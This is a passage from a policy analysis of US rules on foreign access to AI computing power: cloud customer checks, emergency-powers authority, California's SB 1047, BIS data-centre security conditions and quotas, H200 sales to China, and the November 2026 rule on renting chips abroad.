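**Exemptions.** Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if it approved the provider's program for deterring abuse. The program had to list warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, and explain how staff would detect and respond to them. Commerce would also consider whether the provider shared data on abuse through an industry consortium and voluntarily helped police. The exemption is sensible for hacking, because an attacker's behaviour may expose him sooner than his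 identity papers would. It is less sensible for AI, because a sanctioned company's large training run may look exactly like a respectable company's. Exempt providers still had to report foreign customers' large training runs, though they no longer had to establish which customers were foreign.

The Secretary of Commerce could impose "special measures" that restricted or banned accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a particular country. To act against a person, the Secretary needed reasonable grounds to find that the person had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying them to people who did. To act against a country, the Secretary needed to find a significant number of such users or suppliers there. A measure lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers had at least 180 days before they had to comply.

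**Training reports.** A provider had to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in a foreign person's training a large model with potential uses in cyber attacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. In one of Commerce's four examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud, which is how several AI partnerships work. In another, changes during training bring a model within the definition, so the duty to report arises midway. In a third, an American company trains a model for a foreigner on machines in someone else's building, and the company, rather than the building's owner, has to report.

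### One start-up's path through the rule

A start-up in São Paulo might have two founders who own 40% each and a venture fund that owns 20%. It opens an account with an American provider to rent a few hundred chips. The provider collects details of the company and of both founders, who are beneficial owners under the 25% test that banks also use. It checks the company's papers against the Brazilian business register and compares the founders' passports with their faces on a video call. The fund is below the 25% threshold, so the provider has no duty to find out whose money the fund invests unless someone there exercises substantial control over the start-up.

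A year later the start-up wants to train a large model and signs a contract for 110,000 H100s in one data centre. At 989 trillion operations a second each, they have a combined peak of about 1.09 × 10²⁰, just above the cluster size in Order 14110's interim test. (The H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify a number format, so a cluster half as large might have counted too.) If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the time they need to reach 10²⁶ operations is

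$$\frac{10^{26}}{110{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 27\ \text{days}$$

The contract describes a training run, so the provider knows about it and must report it within 15 days. The report gives the start-up's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of chip. It also describes how the start-up protects its model weights and lists any serious security breaches of the past four years. Commerce may send further questions, which the provider has another 15 days to answer.

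The rule lets the provider switch on the chips without waiting for Commerce. If training began on the day of signing, the report could arrive when the run was more than half finished. If the start-up had rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had 15 days to tell the American provider, and Commerce might not have heard until day 30, three days after the model passed the threshold. The special measures would not have helped, because they take months to bind providers and require evidence of malicious cyber activity, which does not include training a model.

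In practice Commerce would usually get more warning than this. Egan and Heim point out that customers have to book thousands of scarce chips well ahead and negotiate with a sales team, so the contract normally comes long before the run. But the start-up could have told the provider that it only wanted to serve an existing chatbot. To suspect otherwise, the provider would then have had to rely on outward signs, such as how the customer wanted the chips connected.

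A provider that failed to report could face a civil fine of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The run in this example uses about 70 million chip-hours, so at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $140 million and the fine could reach $280 million. For wilful violations, the proposal allowed criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

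### Emergency powers as a legal basis

Both orders drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president regulate or block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Both orders relied on the emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in April 2015. Order 13984 later amended that declaration, according to the presidential message to Congress *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (U.S. Government Publishing Office).

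The proposal defined large AI models by their usefulness for cyber attacks because the emergency concerned malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty would not have covered a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was no use for hacking or spreading disinformation, however dangerous the model was.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The ruling probably does not threaten customer checks, which raise no revenue. The Act expressly lets the president require people to keep records of the transactions it covers and to report on them. Blocking a foreigner's dealings, as the special measures would, is also an ordinary use of the Act. The ruling might matter more if a president tried to license AI training in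 general under IEEPA, since three of the six justices in the majority also said that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim powers of such economic importance.

The proposal had two weaker points. IEEPA covers transactions with a foreign interest, but a provider would have had to question its American customers too to find the foreign ones. The Act also bars the president from regulating the exchange of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A foreign publisher whose cloud account fell under a special measure could make a similar argument. A developer could also argue, less convincingly, that its model's weights are information. No court has applied either argument to rented computing power.

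### Objections and replies

In the proposal, Commerce answered comments on its 2021 notice, which companies and others had sent before Order 14110 added AI training to the scheme. Most commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. Commerce replied that each provider could design a program to suit its size and risks, and that American resellers could adopt their supplier's program instead of writing one. It estimated the annualised cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The upper figure assumed that all of the roughly 1,800 telecoms resellers might be selling cloud services, which Commerce thought unlikely. It couldn't estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers know it, or put a value on the benefits.

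Much of the expense came from applying the rule to every foreign account, however small. A rule against hacking can hardly exempt small accounts, because a hacker may need only one cheap server, but a rule about frontier AI can. Egan and Heim's threshold would have limited the work to a few customers of a few rich providers.

Commenters asked how the checks would fit with European and Californian data-protection law. Commerce said that the information was either unprotected or exempt, but did not specify the exemption. The draft rule would require providers to limit access to the records to employees who needed them, and to protect the records by encryption or other means. The proposal left unclear how much data providers would collect from Americans, because the explanatory text described collecting the full list of details from all prospective customers, while the draft rule required it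 only from foreign ones. Commerce also asked whether providers should have to delete their data on accounts that turned out to be wholly American.

Other commenters warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers headquartered outside the United States. Commerce replied that the Secretary would have to consider the competitive harm before choosing a measure, but this doesn't address customers who object to the identity checks themselves. Egan and Heim took the risk seriously. They wanted the US government to persuade Europe and Japan to adopt the same checks, and to threaten to withhold chips if persuasion failed. US providers would probably have lost little business from the largest training runs in 2024, when few providers outside the country could offer tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place. Ordinary web hosting was much easier to move to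 a foreign provider.

The hardest objection to answer came from some commenters who thought that competent attackers would evade the checks. A foreigner could, for example, set up a company in Delaware so that the customer was American on paper. The proposal addressed this by also covering companies in which a foreigner held 25% or exercised substantial control. It also required providers to use reasonable diligence when a customer claimed to be American. A hired American who posed as the owner would often defeat both safeguards. Egan and Heim had hoped that the federal register of company owners would help, but it no longer covers American companies. Their other suggestion, that government investigators should spot-check companies renting chips on a very large scale, is more promising because there are few such companies.

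A customer could also split a project among several providers, much as some bank customers split cash deposits to avoid a report. Providers would have to compare customer lists to notice, which could raise antitrust problems because they are competitors. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what companies may share, along with a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Commerce proposed only to count membership of a data-sharing consortium in favour of providers seeking an exemption.

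### What happened after January 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, according to Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*. In a further order that week, he told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. He did not revoke his own Order 13984. When he revised the cyber emergency later in 2025, he limited its sanctions to foreign persons but left the earlier frameworks mostly intact, according to Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements*.

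Identity checks on a provider's direct foreign customers, and the special measures, still rest on Order 13984, so Commerce could in principle finish that part of the proposal. The training reports and the detailed duties concerning foreign resellers came from Order 14110, which has been revoked, and Commerce would presumably need a new order or statute to revive them. The whole proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed and not enacted in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since. When BIS returned to rented chips in November 2026, according to WilmerHale, it relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which requires no declared emergency.

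### California's alternative

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models that would have imposed a similar duty on cloud providers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The duty would have applied to operators of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, the same threshold as in Order 14110, when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Initially, that meant a model that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

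The operator then had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the cluster for, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to check this information again before each further job of that size for the same customer. It had to keep records of all this for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request.

SB 1047 treated American and foreign customers alike, so a foreign developer would have gained nothing by renting through a Delaware company to look American. Its threshold also exempted small customers, much as Egan and Heim had recommended. But the bill did not require operators to identify a company's beneficial owners, so a shell company with a plausible business purpose could probably have passed the operator's checks. It also did not require operators to report large training runs unless the attorney general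 asked.

SB 1047's most distinctive requirement was that operators be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. Commerce's proposal had no comparable requirement. In the São Paulo example, this ability would have been the only control fast enough to interrupt the 27-day run. However, the bill did not specify when an operator had to use it or give officials a quick way to order a shutdown.

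In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for regulating models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not single out the duties on cluster operators. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, requires transparency from developers of frontier models but does not require cluster operators to identify their customers.

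## Data-centre security as a condition of buying AI chips

Commerce's identity proposal could not apply to a data centre in Abu Dhabi that owns its servers and does not resell anyone else's capacity. But that data centre needs American chips, and BIS decides whether it gets them. American export rules also cover many chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology.

A state that supplies AI chips can make data-centre security a condition of buying them. The operator of a foreign data centre accepts guards, audits, customer checks and visits by American officials, which American law could hardly impose otherwise. In return, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authorises the export of the chips. BIS wrote three sets of such terms between October 2024 and January 2026. It never enforced the most detailed set, and the terms for buyers in China contain the vaguest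 security requirements.

### Approving a data centre in advance

A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company that American officials have vetted, so that exporters can send it approved goods without applying for a licence each time. Companies in China have held this status since 2007. In 2024 the list included a Boeing plant in Tianjin and memory-chip factories owned by Samsung and SK hynix.

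BIS extended the program to data centres on 2 October 2024, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The new status was open to operators in countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where AI chips needed a licence but no US arms embargo applied. It covered most controlled goods that a data centre needs.

The application required an operator to disclose a great deal about its business:

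- its current and potential customers, unless a law or similar obstacle prevented this
- its dealings with governments, armed forces and companies on American restricted-party lists
- the physical security of each site, and the controls on who could log in to the machines
- its plans for cyber security, staff vetting, activity logs and responding to incidents
- how much computing power each intended use needed
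- its network design and service providers
- its training and procedures for complying with export controls

The operator also had to explain how it would manage its supply chain. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to keeping out "prohibited" technology and vendors, but the regulation itself calls for a plan to keep out all Chinese-origin equipment and all Chinese vendors. An operator that already used Chinese network switches would presumably have had to replace them.

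The operator's government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be used safely and securely. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), a committee of officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, chaired by Commerce, then decided whether to approve the site. The committee could visit the site first.

If the committee agreed, BIS would send the operator a letter listing the goods it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS's examples of conditions included barring anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List and capping the computing power supplied to countries of concern. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting on-site reviews by American officials, who had no legal power of their own to enter the building.

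The operator also had to report to BIS every six months. As appropriate, the report would list the chips in stock, when they had arrived and who had received them, and the current customers and how each was using the computing power. The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. BIS could suspend or revoke the status, in whole or in part, and the operator had to tell BIS promptly about any material change to the information in its application.

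These terms gave BIS far more information than the identity proposal, which left customer files with the provider. A data-centre VEU would have sent BIS its customer list twice a year.

The conditions lapsed once the chips no longer needed a licence for that country, or once a licence exception covered them. A cluster could therefore still be used to train powerful models after BIS had relaxed the controls on its chips, but the conditions would no longer require its operator to send BIS reports or allow visits.

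BIS expected only ten applications. It estimated that the paperwork for each would take 29.4 minutes, which is its standard figure for a licensing form and cannot be realistic for a dossier of this kind.

### Country tiers and quotas

BIS rewrote the program little more than three months later. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. In the rule's introduction, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argues that advanced AI models could help malicious actors develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber attacks, but could bring large benefits when "validated entities" run them under secure conditions.

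The rule extended the licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could mostly buy chips without a licence, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, from India to Poland, fell into the middle tier, where BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached its quota and then refuse them.

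BIS set these limits in TPP, not in numbers of chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the main figures, and dividing them by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives the approximate number of H100s.

| What the limit applied to | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One shipment under the small-order exception, above which the exporter had to notify BIS | 3.2 million | 200 |
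| One buyer's total for a year under the small-order exception | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| An order from an ally, above which BIS had to receive the buyer's certificate before shipment | 253 million | 16,000 |
| A middle-tier country's quota for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The largest quota available to a country whose government gave security assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |

An operator that wanted to build on a larger scale could apply for one of two new kinds of VEU status. Universal status allowed companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau, but they had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. National status, for companies headquartered in the middle tier, covered data centres in one named country. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed considered access to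 much more computing power the main benefit of national status.

Universal authorisations limited where an operator could put its chips. It could install no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its capacity in the United States. With a million H100s, for example, it would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in Brazil.

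BIS split the program partly because different companies may own a data centre, own its chips and control who logs in, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) notes. Under the universal authorisation, a company that operated chips owned by another company needed its own authorisation, so it could not avoid the duties by leasing from an approved company.

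### The security requirements

The Diffusion Rule set named security standards for operators, who had previously had more freedom to describe their own security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which contains the standards, first required an operator to have either a history of meeting physical, cyber and personnel standards at large data centres and of obeying American export law, or a credible plan to do so. The operator also had to show a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

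The baseline for cyber security was FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year, according to Coalfire, a company that sells security assessments. The operator also needed "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that a thief who got through one would still face the next. It had to identify threats and weaknesses, calculate how likely and how damaging each risk was, and follow *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service.

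The physical requirements came from three sections of UFC 4-010-05, a Defense Department building standard for rooms where staff handle highly classified intelligence. Such requirements are easiest to meet in a new building. An operator that rented space would have needed the landlord's cooperation, and perhaps a new lease, to alter the walls or doors.

The personnel requirements obliged the operator to vet anyone who could enter the data centre or use its systems, including against the Treasury's sanctions lists. Separately, the Bureau of Industry and Security barred transfers of the chips to companies from China and other embargoed countries, to employees of those countries' governments, and to anyone working for a sanctioned party. The ban also covered people of any nationality who presented a high risk of diverting chips to those countries. The operator would have had to judge that risk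 itself.

The supply-chain security requirement was the most likely to change an operator's business. Hughes Hubbard & Reed expected that many applicants would have to cut their ties to China, at least in AI, and thought BIS had designed the program to make operators choose between American and Chinese suppliers. For an operator in the Gulf with Huawei equipment in its network, this would probably have been a greater burden than hiring guards.

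The rule also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An allied company could keep such weights abroad without a licence only in a facility that met the baseline security standards. BIS also gave cloud providers a new warning sign. If the American subsidiary of a company from outside the allied group rented chips to train such a model, the provider should ask whether the subsidiary planned to send the weights abroad. This would have partly closed a gap in the identity proposal, which did not cover where a finished model went.

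### From suspension to repeal

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Operators would not have had to meet the baseline security standards until 15 January 2026, eight months after the announcement.

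BIS promised a replacement, but Commerce withdrew its draft of a new global rule in March 2026, during or soon after a review by other agencies. The draft would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described any discussions of it as preliminary.

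Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations. The eCFR still listed the supplement on data-centre security in July 2026, and CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still contained it in late August. BIS apparently did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, the same month it issued its rule on renting chips abroad. For a year and a half, a company that looked up the regulations would have found detailed requirements that BIS had told its officials to ignore.

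Probably no data-centre operator ever obtained VEU status. BIS's October 2024 list of approved companies added a column for the type of authorisation, and every entry was "General", the older kind for factories and similar businesses. There seems to be no public record of BIS adding a data-centre operator later, or of American officials inspecting one under the program. Nobody can therefore say from experience whether the inspections would have found anything.

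### Selling H200s to China

On 15 January 2026, the day the Diffusion Rule's baseline security standards had been due to take effect, BIS eased its policy on selling chips to China. It moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth measures how fast a chip can exchange data with its memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both fall below these limits. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory.

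The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The old presumption still applies to Chinese companies elsewhere, so a Chinese cloud company has a real chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but very little chance of getting them for one it owns in Malaysia.

Several conditions protect American customers and have little to do with security. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any order for use in the United States, and that it will not take up factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers for domestic use since the product went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. This cap rises with American sales, so it limits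 China's share more reliably than the total number of chips China receives.

An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a representative sample of its own choosing rather than every chip. It confirms that the chips' computing power, memory and connection speeds are no higher than the exporter claimed. This should catch a manufacturer that understates a chip's performance, but it doesn't cover the buyer or what happens to the chips in China.

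The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on what the buyer says about preventing unauthorised remote use of the chips. BIS explained in the rule's introduction that the buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent such use. The regulation itself requires the exporter to obtain a description of these procedures and send it to BIS. It sets no standard for the procedures and no minimum for the physical security that the exporter must also describe. If the buyer is a cloud provider, the exporter must verify that the provider will not give military or blacklisted parties remote access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them. The exporter must also verify that, unless BIS agrees, the provider will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application.

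BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But unlike the data-centre program, the rule does not require the buyer to accept visits from American officials. BIS could still demand such visits before approving a particular application. Without them, it would have to rely on documents, intelligence and whatever the exporter could find out, and an exporter that hopes to sell more chips has little reason to look closely.

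BIS drew up stricter security rules for a data centre in Poland than for one in China, probably because the China rule relies mainly on limiting what the buyer gets. It excludes chips above a fixed performance level, caps the volume and lets BIS refuse any application, whereas a VEU could have received the best chips available without a separate licence for each shipment. Even so, 50,000 H200s in one place would make a powerful cluster, and a written description of security measures does little to protect it.

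### How much the bargain can achieve

The best argument for attaching conditions to chip sales is that the buyer agrees to them. BIS does not need a foreign court to order an inspection if the operator has accepted one in writing. It also does not need to prove a crime before cutting off supplies, since it can revoke an operator's VEU status or refuse the next licence. Like the cap on TD Bank's growth, the threat of losing chip supplies could matter more than a fine to an operator that plans to expand.

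The threat is strongest when chips improve quickly. In its comments on the Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, reported that the TPP of some members' products had risen almost fourfold in two years. The association cited this increase to complain that one of the rule's limits would soon be out of date, but it also suggests that an operator cut off from new American chips would quickly fall far behind its competitors.

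The threat weakens after delivery, because the chips continue to work even if BIS revokes the operator's status. BIS could keep more of its leverage by approving a large order in instalments. An operator that wanted 50,000 chips might receive 5,000 at a time, with an inspection between deliveries. However, this would delay honest customers and require many more inspectors.

Verification abroad is difficult even when the operator cooperates. An inspector can count servers, test the doors and read the access logs, but cannot easily tell who is behind a remote customer, because the operator supplies the customer list and a shell company may have deceived the operator. The association also doubted that BIS had the resources to run the Diffusion Rule, particularly while the federal government was cutting staff. That doubt applies especially to visits, which require trained people to travel.

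Buyers can also choose suppliers outside the United States. The association warned that complicated American rules would push them to do so even if the alternative technology was less advanced and less secure, and pointed to the expansion of Alibaba's cloud business abroad and a new Huawei data centre in Egypt. The United States would then lose both the sale and any influence over the buyer's security. The association has an obvious interest in fewer restrictions, and although its examples show Chinese companies competing for customers, they don't show that American rules had driven customers to them. Since BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, nobody knows how many buyers would have left.

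Much of the association's case was about quotas. India and Luxembourg would have had the same quota, and one large cloud company could have used up a country's entire allowance. Replacements for broken chips could have counted against a quota, as could half-finished chips each time they moved between factories. These are good objections to the quotas, but they don't apply to requirements for guards, audits and customer checks. An operator that BIS turns away for weak security can improve it, but no operator can do anything about a quota its country has already reached.

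The objection about cost to smaller operators does apply to the security requirements. An annual audit and reinforced walls cost much the same whether a company has 5,000 chips or 500,000, so large cloud providers can afford them more easily. The association thought universal authorisations would create a "global oligopoly". The small-order exception would have helped companies that bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year, but not a regional provider trying to grow beyond that.

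Operators also need to believe that the terms will last. A company that applied for VEU status in late 2024 would have seen BIS rewrite the program within months, then abandon the new version before its security standards applied. If the company had already removed its Chinese equipment and rebuilt its server rooms to a military standard, it would have spent the money for nothing. Operators that remember this will probably wait before spending much on the next American security standard, unless they receive some of the chips first.

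## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad

A data-centre operator that meets every American security condition can still rent its chips to a company that the United States would not allow to buy them. BIS tried to stop this with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means it binds companies at once but BIS may change it after receiving comments. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

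In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale sees the wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue this one.

### How renting got round the ban on buying

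Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. Some exporters began to doubt this in May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A year later, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau*, 2026).

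The same subsidiary could apparently rent the chips it was not allowed to buy, because BIS had advised in 2009 that computing services fell outside its rules. BIS repeated that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500.

The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. That is consistent with a boom in renting chips to Chinese customers, but the import figures don't measure the size of that boom, because smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China and others presumably served local customers.

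In May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning against the use of chips to train AI models for certain prohibited purposes, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The policy applied even when users rented the chips through an IaaS provider, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS told companies that dealt in the chips to watch for warning signs and to avoid "self-blinding", which means choosing not to learn something about a customer. A foreign company that supplied users training models for these purposes could be put on the Entity List even if it had broken no rule. The guidance did not ban rentals, so an operator in Johor could still rent chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work.

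### The licence trigger

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who exports these items, or transfers them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know the items are destined for a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The data centre can be in any foreign country.

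No licence exception applies, and BIS reviews applications case by case. A covered company that wants to buy the same chips for a data centre outside China faces a presumption of denial. Treating rentals more leniently makes some sense because, as Egan and Heim noted, an operator can end a rental at any time.

The National Law Review gives the H100's TPP as 15,832. The number of H100s that crosses the line is therefore

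$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

which means 758 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The same article works out the figures for newer hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number that crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

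The threshold is fixed in TPP, so as chips improve, fewer of them are needed to reach it. Four racks of B300s would fit in a small room.

Only the computing power available to covered companies counts toward the threshold. An operator with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching it. But according to WilmerHale, the calculation adds together the access that all covered companies receive, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each would take the operator over the threshold.

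The operator must also add up the computing power it provides across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. Suppose a company runs two linked sites, in Johor and Bangkok, and each rents 400 H100s to the same Chinese customer. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is well below the threshold and would not need a licence if the sites were unlinked. Because they are linked, their combined 12.7 million TPP counts, and the company needs a licence.

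This definition could cover almost any large cloud provider, because providers commonly network their data centres so that one can take over from another. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves covered companies from the rest. As with the identity proposal, a customer could split its rentals, for example by renting 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers.

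Splitting the chips across sites would work poorly for training a very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users. It is somewhat unclear how the rule applies when a customer connects machines it rents from several providers, because the facilities would share a workload that their owners might not know about.

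The threshold is low compared with earlier American proposals. The cluster size in President Biden's Order 14110 was about 130 times larger, and the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception would have let one buyer import more than twice as much computing power a year. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that directed exporters' attention to data centres of more than 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. A cluster of 758 H100s would draw only about 1 megawatt, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

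A company just below the line could still do useful work. If 757 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform about

$$757 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The threshold therefore keeps frontier training out of reach for a company with one small rental, but leaves room for smaller models. It measures capacity at a given moment and takes no account of time, so an operator needs a licence to rent out 758 chips for a weekend but not to rent out 757 for three years.

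### What a seller must find out about the data centre's customers

If a seller needs a licence only when it knows of a prohibited use, it has a reason not to ask questions. BIS's definition of knowledge already includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. Under the new rule, a seller that wants to show it did not know must also obtain enough information from the data centre about the foreign data centre's own KYC checks, and be able to give that information to BIS.

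A server maker with an order from a Japanese operator would therefore have to ask who rents the operator's machines, how the operator checked those customers and who owns them, even though the server maker has no contract with them. If the operator will not or cannot answer, BIS treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it before shipping. Even if the operator has an innocent reason for not answering, such as a privacy law or a confidentiality clause, the server maker must find the answer elsewhere, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

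Section 744.24 reverses the chip seller's usual position, because a company that may never have sold cloud services collects evidence about a cloud's customers. Under the 2024 identity proposal, an American cloud provider answered for its foreign resellers because it supplied them with capacity. The chip seller has leverage over the cloud operator, which wants the chips, but is less well equipped to judge the evidence, since it will usually see a summary of the operator's checks and not the customer accounts. The law firms' descriptions of the rule include no standard for those checks, and no examiner visits the operator to see whether they work.

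Sellers must also ask whether persons in the embargoed countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A Chinese AI company could otherwise move its headquarters to Singapore and rent chips as a Singaporean company.

It is unclear how far this extends the licence requirement itself. Most of the law firms say the requirement depends on where a company's headquarters are, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also counts companies owned or controlled by people or companies in the embargoed countries. The difference matters for a start-up with offices in Singapore and a majority shareholder who lives in Shenzhen. Because the shareholder is a person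 and has no headquarters, the start-up may have no ultimate parent in China. An accurate KYC check would still show Chinese control, so a cautious seller would apply for a licence.

Jones Day reports that a licence is also necessary when someone uses the remote access to train or supply models for companies in the embargoed countries. For example, a Malaysian software house might rent 1,000 H100s, train a model and deliver it to a bank in Shanghai. The data centre's customer is Malaysian at every level of ownership, but the chips have been used on behalf of a Chinese company. To discover this, the server maker would need to know whom its customer's customer was supplying. WilmerHale expects that companies will need to investigate these distant parties more closely. However, the rule requires a licence only from those who know about such an arrangement, so an operator that has asked sensible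 questions and received plausible but false answers has a fair defence.

### Chips that are already installed

Most export rules apply when goods move, but BIS extended this one to chips that stay where they are. Its regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in either an item's end use or who has it. BIS therefore considers it a transfer when an operator starts using its chips to supply covered companies above the threshold, and the operator needs a licence before doing so.

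A server maker might, for example, sell 2,000 H100s to an operator in Thailand that has no Chinese customers. A year later, the operator agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou. Nothing crosses a border, and the server maker has no part in the new contract. The operator must still apply to BIS, because 1,000 H100s amount to 15.8 million TPP. It would have to apply even if it had bought the chips second-hand from another Thai company. Section 744.24 doesn't exempt American operators abroad either.

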